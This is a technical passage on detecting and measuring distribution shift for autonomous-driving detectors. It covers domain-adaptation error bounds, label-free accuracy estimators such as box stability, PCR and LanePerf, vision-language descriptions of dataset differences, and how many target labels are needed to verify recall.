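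After some kinds of training, a small measured difference is almost no evidence that a model works well on the target data. In domain-adversarial training, one network learns the perception task while a second is trained to classify, from the first network's internal features, whether an image is from the source or the target. The perception network is also trained to make the second network fail. After enough training, a two-sample test on those features will probably find little difference, however many errors the model makes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, warns against removing all information about the domain if the two domains need different decision rules. A detector for both Germany and the United States needs such information to predict the length of a car it can see only from behind.

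### The same laser points, a different correct box

A LiDAR directly behind a parked car receives no points that show the car's length, so the detector must guess it from its training data. Wang and colleagues note that the best-selling car in Germany was the Volkswagen Golf, a compact about 4 metres long, while the best-seller in the United States was the Ford F-Series, a truck about 5 metres long. The average car length is 3.89 m in KITTI and 4.80 m in Waymo, so the best guess for an identical set of points would differ by 0.91 m between the two datasets.

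If the rest of the box is perfect, a length of 3.89 m instead of 4.80 m gives an IoU of 0.81, which still passes the usual threshold of 0.7. But if the box's width is also 10% too small and its height 5% too small, the IoU is 0.69 and the detection fails.

This is a form of concept shift, and comparing the points on such cars can't reveal it, because the points themselves don't differ. Comparing entire scans would reveal many differences between the two countries, including some related to car length, since many cars are visible from the side. But the resulting distance would combine these with differences in trees, road widths and laser beams, so it wouldn't show that the boxes would be too short.

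More input can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. A car that overtakes the recording vehicle shows its side as well as its rear, so a team could try to estimate typical car lengths from a sequence of scans. Other concept shifts leave no trace in the recordings, so more input doesn't help. For example, the target annotators may include mirrors in the box when the source annotators don't.

### A floor on the difference, when safety needs a ceiling

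A mathematical link between distance and error does exist. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for tasks with two possible labels. As *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) states the result, for any model,

target error ≤ source error + 2 · TV + D.

Here TV is the total variation distance between the source and target inputs. D is the share of inputs whose correct label differs between source and target, calculated on whichever of the two sets gives the smaller share.

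Suppose D is zero, and let A be the set of inputs on which the model errs. The source error is the share of source inputs in A, and the target error is the share of target inputs in A. By the definition of total variation distance, these shares differ by at most TV, so the target error can exceed the source error by at most TV. The factor of 2 in the published bound therefore makes it looser than necessary when every answer is either right or wrong.

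The team therefore needs an upper bound on the distance to guarantee a maximum target error. A classifier that tells source from target gives only a lower bound, because a better classifier might find a larger difference. In the road tests of Lu and colleagues, for example, the lower bound between weeks was 0.07. If the true distance were also 0.07, a model with a 5% error on the source would have at most a 12% error on the target. If the true distance were 0.5, the limit would be 55%.

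When a classifier separates two cities almost perfectly, the measured distance is close to 1 and the bound allows any target error up to 100%. The bound is therefore uninformative for most real changes of city, and for small changes the team can't confirm that it applies.

Collecting more recordings doesn't solve the problem. If the source can produce a trillion different images with equal probability, and the target produces only a random half of them, the distance between the two is 0.5. But a team with 20,000 frames from each would almost certainly never see the same image twice, so its samples would look like two samples from one distribution. Real images have more structure than those in this example, and a classifier can use it, but the team has to assume that this structure covers every difference that matters.

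A second bound from the same work replaces total variation with a narrower distance, which measures how much the rate of disagreement between two models of a chosen type can change from source to target. For simple types of model, a team can estimate this distance from a finite sample. With deep networks, the team would have to search for the pair whose disagreement changes most, and a search that stops early again gives only a lower limit on the distance. The bound's last term also changes, to the combined error of the single model that does best on source and target together, and measuring that error requires target labels.

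### What no method can do without labels

The limit doesn't depend on the choice of distance. In a task with two labels, two possible target cities could have identical images but opposite correct labels for every image. A model that errs on 5% of images in the first city would then err on 95% in the second. Any check that uses only source data and unlabelled target images receives the same data in both cases, so it must return the same answer. The error estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 50%, which is wrong by 45 points in either city.

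No real city reverses every label, but the example shows that a label-free check always relies on an assumption about the labels. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and colleagues (2010) studied which assumptions are enough for adapting a model to a new domain, including a small distance between the unlabelled sets and the existence of one model with low error on both. They also examined reweighting, which Lu and colleagues used to correct their driving statistics. Reweighting can greatly improve learning on one task and badly harm it on another, even when the available training data look identical for both.

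Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that adaptation can remain hard even under very favourable conditions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents their theorem for a case where the narrower distance between the two sets is zero, some model in the chosen class makes no errors on the target, and every region of inputs is at least half as common in the source as in the target. The number of recordings a method needs still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Ben-David and Urner also proved that, in other settings, unlabelled target data helps and can make up most of the sample.

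These theorems concern learning a model for the target. Scoring an existing model is easier under the same coverage condition. If D is zero and every region is at least half as common in the source as in the target, then the region where the model errs can be at most twice as common in the target. A source error of 5% can therefore rise to at most 10%. However, the condition has to hold for the model's errors, which may be concentrated in a small region that the team hasn't thought to check.

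Even a guarantee that the labels follow the same rules in both sets doesn't help with conditions the source doesn't cover. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that matching the appearance of two sets can't supply labels for inputs about which the source contains no information. Suppose 30% of the target frames were taken at night, the source has only daytime frames, and the model errs on 5% of daytime frames in both sets. Its error at night could be anything from 0 to 100%, so its overall target error is between 3.5% and 33.5%.

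If only 1% of the target frames were outside the source's coverage, the same calculation would give a range of 4.95% to 5.95%. A team can estimate the uncovered share with an unfamiliarity score, provided that the embedding responds to the conditions that harm the team's model. The team should also check what the uncovered 1% contains, because an average error of 5.95% would not be reassuring if that 1% included most of the pedestrians crossing in the dark.

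## Estimating accuracy without labels

A distance between two sets of recordings can at best rank target cities. An accuracy estimator predicts the model's actual score on the target set, which a team can compare with the minimum it needs. Most estimators for detectors follow the same recipe:

1. Take labelled recordings and make many altered copies, for example by blurring or darkening the images. The original labels still apply.
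2. Run the model on every copy. Calculate its true mAP from the labels, and also a score that needs no labels, such as its average confidence.
3. Fit a line that predicts mAP from the label-free score.
4. Calculate the score on the unlabelled target set and read the estimated mAP off the line.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Copy | Label-free score | True mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.90 | 41 |
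| Slightly blurred | 0.80 | 33 |
| Darkened | 0.70 | 28 |
| Very noisy | 0.60 | 18 |

The least-squares line through these points is mAP = 74 × score − 25.5. If the model scores 0.72 on the target set, its estimated mAP is 27.8. The estimate is right only if the target falls on the same line as the copies. If something that doesn't affect the score lowers the true mAP to 20, the estimate is 7.8 points too high, and the team can't discover this without labels.

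Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe *Bounding Box Stability Against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization Across Environments* as the first work to estimate a detector's accuracy in this way. For vehicles, they used ten labelled datasets, including BDD100K, Cityscapes, KITTI, the everyday photographs of COCO and the low-light photographs of ExDark. They took a 250-image sample from each dataset and made 50 copies of it, each with three random changes, such as to brightness, colour or rotation. They fitted the line to the copies from nine datasets, used it to estimate mAP on the unaltered images of the tenth, and repeated this with each dataset as the target. They did the same for pedestrians with nine datasets.

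The targets are therefore real datasets that differ from the source, and most show streets. But the vehicle detector was trained on COCO and the pedestrian detector on CrowdHuman, which contains crowd photographs, so the results may not carry over to a detector trained on driving recordings. The team also needs more than one labelled dataset to copy this set-up, because a line fitted to copies of a single source set would not reflect differences between cities or cameras.

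To be useful, an estimator should be more accurate than a constant guess, which ignores the target recordings and predicts the average true mAP of the other datasets. Yang and colleagues don't report this baseline, but its average error, calculated from their true scores, is 5.0 points for vehicles and 5.8 for pedestrians.

### Average confidence and thresholded confidence

The simplest label-free score is average confidence. If a classifier is right as often as its confidence implies, an average confidence of 80% means it is right on 80% of images.

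Thresholded confidence corrects for a classifier that is consistently too confident. Suppose the classifier is right on 80% of labelled source images. The team finds the confidence level that 80% of those images exceed, then calculates the share of target images above that level. If 65% exceed it, the estimated accuracy on the target images is 65%.

A detector gives a confidence to each box instead of each image, and neither the average confidence nor the share of boxes above a threshold is an mAP. Yang and colleagues therefore used both as scores in the regression. The table gives the average error, in points of mAP, for a RetinaNet detector with a ResNet-50 backbone. The Fréchet distance measures how far the target images are from the training images in the detector's feature space.

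| Label-free score | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 7.60 | 4.13 |
| Thresholded confidence | 4.46 | 4.13 |
| Fréchet distance | 7.02 | 3.76 |
| Box stability | 2.25 | 3.29 |
| Constant guess | 4.99 | 5.84 |

For vehicles, average confidence and the Fréchet distance did worse than the constant guess, and thresholded confidence was only half a point better. All the scores beat the constant guess for pedestrians.

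Some errors are much larger than the averages suggest. On DETRAC, a set of traffic-camera recordings, average confidence missed the true mAP of 41.1 by 31 points. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* that thresholded confidence missed a true DETRAC score of 39.9 by 62 points. That estimate must have been above 100 or below 0, which is impossible for mAP but possible for an estimate from a straight line. A team would notice an impossible value, but it wouldn't notice a plausible one that was 31 points out.

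### Agreement between models

Another approach is to train a second model on the same source data, starting from different random weights, and measure how often the two models disagree on the target data. When they disagree, at least one is wrong, so more disagreement should mean more errors.

The method fails if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 20 of 100 source images. They give the same wrong answer on 12, and each gets 8 wrong that the other gets right, so they disagree on 16. On 100 target images, each misclassifies 40. They give the same wrong answer on 32, and each again gets 8 wrong that the other gets right. They still disagree on 16 images, although their error rate has doubled.

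*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to agreement methods but doesn't test it. *LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) leaves these methods out of its comparison because training several models takes a lot of resources. So neither study shows how accurately agreement would estimate a driving detector's performance. Agreement would also be misleading when two detectors miss the same pedestrian, because they would count as agreeing perfectly.

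### Box stability under feature dropout

Box stability measures how much a detector's boxes move when the team disturbs the network. Yang and colleagues run the detector once normally and once with dropout, which sets random elements of its internal feature maps to zero. They then pair up the boxes from the two runs so that the pairs overlap as well as possible. For an image with n pairs, the stability is the average overlap,

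BoS = (1/n) · Σⱼ IoU(bⱼ, b′ⱼ),

where bⱼ is a normal box and b′ⱼ is its partner under dropout. If a box 100 pixels wide moves sideways by 10 pixels, its IoU with the original is 90/110, or 0.82. The idea is that a detector places boxes firmly around objects it recognises well, and less firmly in difficult scenes.

The number of pairs is the smaller of the two box counts, so boxes without a partner don't affect the stability score. If dropout removes half of the boxes and leaves the other half exactly in place, the score is still 1.

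For RetinaNet with ResNet-50, box stability estimated accuracy on vehicles with an average error of 2.25 points, less than half that of a constant guess. Its error was larger for three other detectors, at 3.8 to 4.8 points. For RetinaNet with a Swin transformer, a newer type of network, thresholded confidence had a smaller error than box stability, at 3.4 points against 4.7. Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout may disturb transformers less.

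The method needs a set of images. Yang and colleagues found only a weak link between stability and accuracy for individual images and boxes, but errors in the accuracy estimates were fairly low once the target set had more than 50 images. A team can use the method to estimate a detector's score for a city, but not to find the frames on which the detector fails.

### Prediction Consistency and Reliability

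A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes around an object. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the most confident box and discards the others around it. Yoo and colleagues use the discarded boxes to calculate two scores, consistency and reliability, which together make up PCR. PCR needs only one run of the detector and involves no randomness, whereas box stability needs two runs and can give a different result each time.

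Consistency concerns the final boxes in which the detector has little confidence. For a final box Bᵢ, let Mᵢ be the smallest rectangle that encloses all of its overlapping proposals. The consistency of the box is

Cᵢ = ½ · [IoU(Bᵢ, Mᵢ) + 1 − dᵢ/rᵢ],

where dᵢ is the distance between the centres of Bᵢ and Mᵢ, and rᵢ is half the diagonal of Bᵢ. Suppose Bᵢ is 60 by 80 pixels, and Mᵢ is 80 by 100 with its centre 5 pixels to the right. The IoU is 4,800/8,000, or 0.6. The half-diagonal is 50 pixels, so the second part is 1 − 5/50, or 0.9. Cᵢ is their average, 0.75.

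The consistency of an image with N final boxes is

S_C = (1/N) · Σᵢ w(hᵢ) · Cᵢ, with w(h) = 1/(1 + exp(60(h − 0.5))),

where hᵢ is the confidence of the box. The weight w is almost 1 at a confidence of 0.3 and almost 0 at 0.7. If the proposals keep returning to the same place but the detector never becomes confident, Yoo and colleagues take this as a sign that there is no object there. High consistency should therefore go with low mAP, and it did in their data.

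Reliability is the share of the proposals, weighted by confidence, that belong to confident final boxes:

S_R = Σ v(h) over proposals around final boxes with confidence above 0.5 / Σ v(h) over all proposals,

with v(h) = 0.2 + 0.8/(1 + exp(−10(h − 0.5))).

For example, an image might contain one confident box, with proposals at 0.9 and 0.7, and one doubtful box, with proposals at 0.3 and 0.2. The weights are 0.99, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.24, so reliability is 1.89/2.42, or 0.78. High reliability should go with high mAP. The regression then uses the averages of both scores over the dataset:

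estimated mAP = w₀ + w₁ · S̄_C + w₂ · S̄_R.

These formulas use the settings in the main text, but the supplement gives different ones, including a confidence threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5. Yoo and colleagues also compared the errors of different settings in the same experiments they report results from, so the results may be slightly optimistic. However, PCR beat box stability with every setting they tried.

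PCR is still vulnerable to confident mistakes. If a detector mistakes a person on a poster for a pedestrian and makes many confident proposals there, the reliability score goes up. The consistency score doesn't correct this, because it gives confident boxes almost no weight.

### Changing only the altered copies

Yoo and colleagues tested the procedure with two kinds of altered copies. The first used the changes Yang and colleagues had chosen, such as brightness and colour. The second used ten corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and snow, each at five levels of severity. Yoo and colleagues argue that the corruptions are more realistic and cover a wider range of mAP, from near 0 to 40.

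The table averages the errors for four detectors. The constant guess again comes from the true scores of the other unaltered datasets, since Yoo and colleagues don't report one.

| Label-free score | Vehicles, first kind | Vehicles, corruptions | Pedestrians, first kind | Pedestrians, corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Thresholded confidence | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
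| Box stability | 4.9 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| PCR | 3.5 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Constant guess | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

PCR was the most accurate estimator in every column, but with corrupted copies, none of the estimators beat the constant guess for vehicles. A combination of PCR and box stability reached 5.15 points there, about the same as the constant guess.

The choice of copies mattered as much as the choice of score. For RetinaNet with ResNet-50, box stability had an error of 3.1 points for vehicles with the first kind of copies and 13.5 with the second. The detector and the target datasets were the same, so the whole increase came from the copies. (Yang and colleagues had reported 2.25 with the first kind. Yoo and colleagues had to rerun the method with modified code because the published code and paper didn't quite match.)

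The true mAP of this detector ranged from 26.2 to 42.4 across the ten vehicle datasets. Yoo and colleagues report only the size of each error, but if all the errors were underestimates, the estimates from box stability all fell between 18.6 and 21.5, which means the line was nearly flat. Heavy corruption had probably lowered the average mAP of the copies without changing box stability enough to explain the drop.

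On the same assumption, PCR's estimates ranged from about 25 to 32 and were generally higher for datasets with higher true scores. Consistent underestimation would then account for much of its 6.6-point error for this detector. If a team corrected each estimate by the average error on the other nine datasets, the error would fall to about 3.6 points, compared with 4.9 points for a constant guess. A team should therefore check the line on unaltered labelled recordings before using it on a target.

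Corruptions that look more realistic don't necessarily make better copies for fitting the regression line. The test datasets all had an mAP above 25, so the severely corrupted copies were of little use for estimating mAP on them. When Yoo and colleagues removed copies with an mAP below 5, PCR's average error for vehicles fell from 5.7 to 5.2 points. They also found that errors grew with the severity of the corruption.

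A team doesn't know in advance how severe the shift in its target data is. It also can't assume that a synthetic corruption is a good substitute for the real condition it is named after, since Agnihotri and colleagues found that scores in synthetic fog were a poor guide to scores in real fog. Neither kind of copy reproduces smaller cars, a different street layout or a raised camera.

The pedestrian test is probably also easier than a real move to a new city. CityPersons consists of pedestrian labels for Cityscapes images, and both are among the nine datasets. When either was the target, the regression could therefore include copies of images from the same streets.

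### Estimating lane detection

Lane detection is a harder case because the correct answer can be no lanes at all. Wu and colleagues estimated the F1 score of CLRNet, a camera-based lane detector. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted lanes that are correct, with recall, the share of real lanes found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Their estimator, LanePerf, is a small network that they trained on labelled source segments of about 200 frames to predict CLRNet's F1 on each segment. It takes CLRNet's features for each predicted lane, averaged over the lanes, and a CLIP embedding of the image. It doesn't use altered copies. If CLRNet predicts no lanes, LanePerf replaces the lane features with a learned default and still uses the image.

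They tested LanePerf on OpenLane, a driving dataset with tags for place, weather and time of day. They had first considered moving between datasets but found that differences in labelling style made the results hard to compare, so they kept the labelling rules the same. The table shows CLRNet's true loss of F1 in each condition and the average error of two estimators on single segments, all in points out of 100.

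| Source → target | True loss | LanePerf error | Average confidence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential → highway | 0 | 10.3 | 7.4 |
| Residential → suburbs | 3 | 10.2 | 12.2 |
| Residential → urban | 19 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Residential → parking lot | 23 | 18.8 | 19.5 |
| Clear → cloudy | 6 | 11.9 | 14.5 |
| Clear → overcast | 7 | 10.7 | 12.8 |
| Clear → foggy | −2 | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| Clear → rainy | 14 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
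| Daytime → dawn or dusk | 7 | 11.8 | 14.5 |
| Daytime → night | 2 | 11.3 | 9.8 |

LanePerf's average error was 11.7 points, compared with 13.0 for average confidence. In seven of the ten conditions, its error was larger than the loss it was supposed to reveal. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the errors are for single segments while the losses are for whole conditions. Over many segments, overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel out. Wu and colleagues don't report the error for a whole condition, which a team would need to decide whether to deploy at night.

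More elaborate corrections for overconfidence made the estimates worse. Thresholded confidence had an average error of 18.3 points. Another method, which takes the difference between F1 and average confidence on the source and adds it to the target's confidence, had an error of 17.6. Wu and colleagues think these methods fit the source too closely because they are calibrated only on source conditions.

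LanePerf may be more useful for choosing segments to inspect. Its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.73 with the true scores (1 is a perfect ranking), compared with 0.67 for average confidence. LanePerf's correlation was lowest in parking lots, at 0.51, where CLRNet also performed worst.

### Why confidence can run high

Zang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why confidence can hide errors. Their results come from radar used to detect ships and buoys off Yantai, China, not from driving data. Their detector divides the radar's range into cells and classifies each cell as a type of target or as clutter (reflections from the waves). They estimate the share of cells it misclassifies rather than mAP.

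The average confidence method estimates the error rate as 1 minus the detector's average confidence. Zang and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the earth mover's distance between the detector's probabilities and its own predicted labels. No other set of labels is closer to those probabilities, so the method measures the detector against the most favourable labels possible.

Their correction, probabilistic optimal transport (POT), replaces the detector's answers with the class proportions in the source data. In an invented example, half of the source cells contain a ship. In a rougher sea, the detector classifies eight of ten cells as clutter and two as ships, with 95% confidence each time. Average confidence gives an estimated error of 5%. But if half of the cells still contain ships, the detector must have missed at least three ships, so its error across the ten cells is at least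 30%.

POT pairs the ten outputs with five ship labels and five clutter labels at the lowest total cost. Seven pairs match and cost 0.05 each, while three don't and cost 0.95 each. The average cost is 0.32, so the estimated error is 32%.

A second version, TPOT, counts the pairs whose cost exceeds a threshold instead of averaging the costs. Zang and colleagues set the threshold so that the count matches the true error on labelled source data.

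The proof shows that the error estimated from average confidence is too low whenever it is smaller than the difference between the predicted and true class proportions. In other cases, the estimate can be too high. For example, a detector that is always right but only 60% confident would have an estimated error of 40% and a true error of zero.

It did happen in much of the sea data. Zang and colleagues used 71 recordings made over less than three days. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each on the other 70. The table gives the average difference between the estimated and true error rates, in percentage points. Each range of true error rates has equal weight in the average, so a large number of easy recordings can't dominate it.

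| Number of classes | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | POT | TPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.2 | 27.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 38.3 | 31.8 | 9.5 | 6.2 |

These are very large gains, but they depend on the class proportions staying the same. The proportions probably changed little here, since the radar covered the same stretch of sea with the same two buoys. They would often change in a new city. If motorcycles rise from 10% to 30% of the objects, a perfect and fully confident detector would still have an estimated error of 20%.

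POT also does not detect errors that leave the proportions unchanged. If the detector misses two ships and mistakes two waves for ships, the totals are still right and the error estimate stays low.

The camera studies don't isolate the effect of confident errors. Yang and colleagues found that changes in box position under dropout predicted mAP better than changes in confidence, and they suggest that confidence stays high even when a box moves a lot. But a false box can also be stable, so measuring box movement doesn't solve the problem of confident errors.

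### Objects that leave no box

An object that the detector misses completely has no box, so it can't directly affect a score calculated from boxes. Suppose a detector finds all ten pedestrians in one set of images and has no false detections, so its AP is 100. In a second set it finds only five of ten, and its AP is 50. If the five boxes are as stable and confident as the ten were, every box-based score is the same for both sets.

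The regression can account for missed objects indirectly. In a darkened copy, the detector misses some pedestrians and is less certain about others, so the regression line links a given loss of certainty to a given number of misses. The accuracy estimate will be too high if the detector misses more objects in the target data than the line predicts for that loss of certainty, for example because parked cars hide many pedestrians.

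Yang and colleagues observed a strong correlation when mAP was above about 15, but warn that it might not hold at 1 or 2, where too many objects have no predicted box. This warning covers only very low scores, but missed objects can lower mAP by ten points and still leave it well above zero.

Yoo and colleagues tested the 10% of images in each vehicle dataset with the lowest mAP. The average error on these images was 13.1 points for PCR and 13.9 for box stability. Most of these errors are probably overestimates, since the true scores were very low. Fitting a separate line only to copies with an mAP below 5 reduced the errors to 5.6 and 6.7 points, but a team would have to know its model was failing before it could choose that line.

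Wu and colleagues give a lane-detection example in which the vehicle is turning and there are no lanes to detect. With no detections to average, the average-confidence estimate defaults to zero, while LanePerf uses the image to give an estimate closer to the true score. The more dangerous case is when lanes are visible but the detector finds none. LanePerf could in principle distinguish the two cases, but the example doesn't show that it does.

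### Pedestrians and distant objects

Because mAP averages over classes, even an accurate estimate of it can hide a failure on pedestrians. Yang and colleagues addressed this by estimating accuracy separately for pedestrians and cars, using five datasets and a detector trained on both classes. Estimates based on box stability had an average error of 3.2 points for pedestrians and 5.4 for cars. Guessing a constant would have given errors of 10.2 and 6.3 points, so the method improved on a constant guess much more for pedestrians than for cars.

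Some of the errors were still large compared with the scores. On KITTI, the true AP for pedestrians was 11.9 and the estimate was off by 4.6 points. For cars, the true AP was 43.7 and the estimate was off by 12.5 points.

When Yoo and colleagues estimated mAP for detectors with several classes, PCR lost most of its advantage. Its average error was 7.8 points, compared with 8.0 for box stability, and box stability did better for both detectors with Swin transformers.

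Neither Yang and colleagues nor Yoo and colleagues break down their errors by distance or object size. A team can calculate the scores for small boxes alone and fit a separate line to them. But distant pedestrians are the ones a detector is most likely to miss, so that line would be based only on the boxes the detector did output.

### Whether the errors are small enough

An estimator is useful for deployment only if its errors are clearly smaller than the losses it needs to detect. The table compares losses from earlier sections with typical estimation errors in the vehicle tests. The errors come from other detectors and datasets, so the comparison is only rough.

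| Change | Drop from source | Typical estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| City → non-city, BDD100K | 3.0 AP | 3.5–5.7 |
| Daytime → other hours, BDD100K | 7.0 AP | 3.5–5.7 |
| Clear day → night, ACDC | 11.5 AP at an IoU of 0.5 | 4.8–10.2 |
| Clear day → fog, simulated in SHIFT | 25.9 mAP | 3.5–5.7 |
| Clear day → night, simulated in SHIFT | 31.5 mAP | 3.5–5.7, or about 13 if most objects are missed |

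PCR's average error was 3.5 points with one kind of copy and 5.7 with the other. Errors were larger for AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, the score used on ACDC. For that score, Yang and colleagues reported an error of 4.8 points with box stability, and Yoo and colleagues reported 10.2 points with PCR and corrupted copies.

An estimator should therefore show when a detector loses half its score in fog or at night. It can't reliably detect a three-point loss, and it could easily miss a seven-point loss.

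Confirming that a detector meets a minimum score is harder than detecting a collapse. Suppose a team requires an mAP of 30 and PCR gives an estimate of 34. If the errors are normally distributed with an average size of 5.7 points, their standard deviation is about 7.1, and there is a 29% chance that the true score is below 30. To be 95% sure of reaching 30, the team would need an estimate of about 42. With an average error of 3.5 points, it would need about 37. The vehicle detectors in these tests scored at most 44 on any dataset, so requiring an estimate of 42 would rule out almost all of them.

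Even this calculation is optimistic, because a new city isn't a random draw from the test datasets. On KITTI, PCR's estimates for vehicles were off by 6 to 14 points, depending on the detector and the copies. A label-free estimate also stays the same if only the labelling rules change, so a low average error in tests with consistent labels doesn't show that the estimate will be accurate after such a change.

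A team with labelled recordings from several cities can measure an estimator's error for its own model. It sets aside one city's labels, estimates the model's score there, and compares the estimate with the true score and with a constant guess. If the estimator doesn't beat the constant guess in the labelled cities, the team has little reason to rely on it in a new one.

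## Finding the cause, buying labels and deciding whether to deploy

Neither a two-sample test nor an accuracy estimator identifies what has changed in the target recordings, and the team has to know that before choosing a remedy.

### From an alarm to a cause

The easiest step is to split both sets by metadata the vehicles already record, such as time, position and camera, and repeat the test on matching parts. If a classifier tells source frames from target frames with 90% accuracy, but with only 55% accuracy when both sets contain only daytime frames, most of the measured difference comes from the time of day. If accuracy stays at 90% for one camera and falls to about 50% for the others, the team should check that camera before considering the city as a cause.

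Metadata covers only what someone thought to record, so the team has to look at images to find anything else. It can start with the images that the classifier ranks as most typical of the target, or with the neighbourhoods that Lu and colleagues' method flags. A person can review a few dozen images in minutes but may miss subtle differences, and reviewing thousands takes too long.

Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, give this job to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. Their method compares objects of one class, such as pedestrians, instead of whole street scenes. It cuts out a patch around each object and marks the object with a red box. Two stages follow:

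1. The vision-language model looks at 20 random patches from each set and writes ten possible differences. It does this three times.
2. A second model, which measures how well a picture matches a text, scores every patch in both sets against every description. The ranking uses the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a random target patch matches the description better than a random source patch. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

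To test such methods, Truetsch and colleagues built AD-Diff Bench, which has 320 pairs of image sets with a known difference. They collected 180 pairs through web image search. Another 60 come from the human annotations in KITTI, Waymo Open and nuImages, which contains single camera images and is related to nuScenes. For the last 80, they used CLIP to pick matching patches from the same three datasets. A language model scored each description 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. On more than 1,000 descriptions from an older benchmark, it gave the same score as a person 80.3% of the time.

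The table gives average scores in percent, first for the top-ranked description and then for the best of the top five. The one-stage method shows the model 100 images from each set and has it propose and rank the differences in a single step.

| Method | Web images | Annotated driving images | CLIP-selected driving images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, from the patches | 73 / 88 | 56 / 78 | 64 / 80 |
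| Two stages, from captions of the patches | 70 / 83 | 60 / 83 | 63 / 81 |
| One stage | 64 / 85 | 53 / 70 | 49 / 62 |

The annotated driving images were mostly the hardest. Some of their differences are hard for people to identify too, such as whether a car is parked or has stopped with its driver inside. The best-of-five scores slightly overstate the method's usefulness, because a team would still have to work out which of the five descriptions is right.

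Nearly every image in these sets shows the difference, but a real difference between two cities may affect only a few objects. Truetsch and colleagues therefore diluted the differences in 39 of the annotated pairs by adding images from a third set to both sets in each pair. Accuracy held steady until the added images made up about half of each set, then fell quickly. No method reliably described differences that affected very few images. Such differences can still matter. For example, ambulances account for only 42 of the 784,444 vehicle annotations in nuImages.

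Sampling alone could explain much of this failure. The first stage receives at most 60 target patches. If 1% of target patches show a new feature, the chance that at least one of the 60 shows it is 45%. At one patch in a thousand the chance is 6%, and at the frequency of ambulances it is 0.3%. The second stage covers every patch, but it can rank only the descriptions that the first stage produced. A team worried about a particular rare object should write the description itself, sort the target patches by how well they match, and look at the best matches. The AUROC would not help, because a feature in one patch in a thousand can raise it by only 0.0005.

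The one-stage method also reported differences that didn't exist. When Truetsch and colleagues fully shuffled images between two sets, the method still described the original difference in 35% of cases. They think the model recognised two kinds of image within the mixture. A team can check its own set-up for this error by running it on two random halves of the source set.

Truetsch and colleagues also compared pedestrians in Singapore's Queenstown district with pedestrians in Boston's Seaport. Five of the top eight descriptions were about construction, such as people in work vests. They count all eight as correct, but some of their evidence is indirect. For "people wearing t-shirts" they cite average temperatures of 27.8 °C in Singapore and 11.0 °C in Boston, which makes the description plausible but doesn't show that the patches fit it. The AUROCs listed for three descriptions are between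 0.541 and 0.547, so these features barely separate the two cities.

Even a correct description of a shift gives only a possible cause of errors. T-shirts may not affect a pedestrian detector, but work vests might if few people in the source set wear them. The team can look into this using its existing source labels, by comparing the share of construction workers the detector finds with the share of other pedestrians it finds.

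The patches also don't cover everything in a scene. In the Singapore comparison, they came from boxes that people had drawn. With unlabelled recordings, a detector has to supply the boxes, so the comparison leaves out any pedestrian the detector misses. It also leaves out things that don't get boxes, such as a flooded road.

### How many labels settle the question

A small labelled sample from the target set lets you measure the model's errors directly, including those that no label-free check can reliably find, such as missed pedestrians and boxes drawn under different rules.

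Take recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. If the true recall is p and the team wants a margin of error of d at 95% confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

independent objects. For a recall near 90% and a margin of 2 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or 865. Pedestrians from one drive aren't independent, so the team has to multiply this by the design effect. With a design effect of 5, it needs about 4,320 pedestrians.

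| Margin at 90% recall | Independent objects | Objects with a design effect of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ± 5 points | 139 | 692 |
| ± 2 points | 865 | 4,322 |
| ± 1 point | 3,458 | 17,288 |

A design effect of 5 could come from labelling 41 pedestrians per drive with a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, since 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. The team would then need about 105 drives. If it labels only 11 pedestrians per drive, the design effect falls to 2, and about 1,730 pedestrians from 157 drives give the same margin. Recording about 50% more drives would therefore reduce the number of labels by 60%.

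If a frame contains two pedestrians on average, labelling 4,320 pedestrians requires 2,160 frames. Cordts and colleagues give seven minutes a frame as the upper limit for coarse outlines, and at that rate these frames would take about 250 hours to label. Drawing boxes around a single class should be quicker.

Often the team needs to know only whether recall is above a minimum, which takes fewer labels. Suppose the minimum is 85% and the true recall is 90%. About 280 independent objects, or 1,400 with a design effect of 5, give an 80% chance of showing at the 5% significance level that the model passes. If the true recall is only 70%, about 42 independent objects, or 210 with the design effect, give the same chance of showing that it fails. It therefore makes sense to label a small first batch and buy the rest only if the model hasn't failed. The team should fix the number of batches in advance,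 because testing after each one and stopping at the first pass makes a false pass more likely.

Rare objects make labelling expensive. Engadget's *Waymo to test its driverless system in ten new cities in 2025* (2025) reports that fire trucks and ambulances look slightly different from one city or state to another, so they are an obvious thing to check. But at the rate in nuImages, a team would have to label about 19,000 vehicles in a random sample for each ambulance it found. Even if the detector found all 42 ambulances in a sample, the team could claim only that recall is above 93%, assuming each ambulance came from a separate encounter.

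### Sampling by condition

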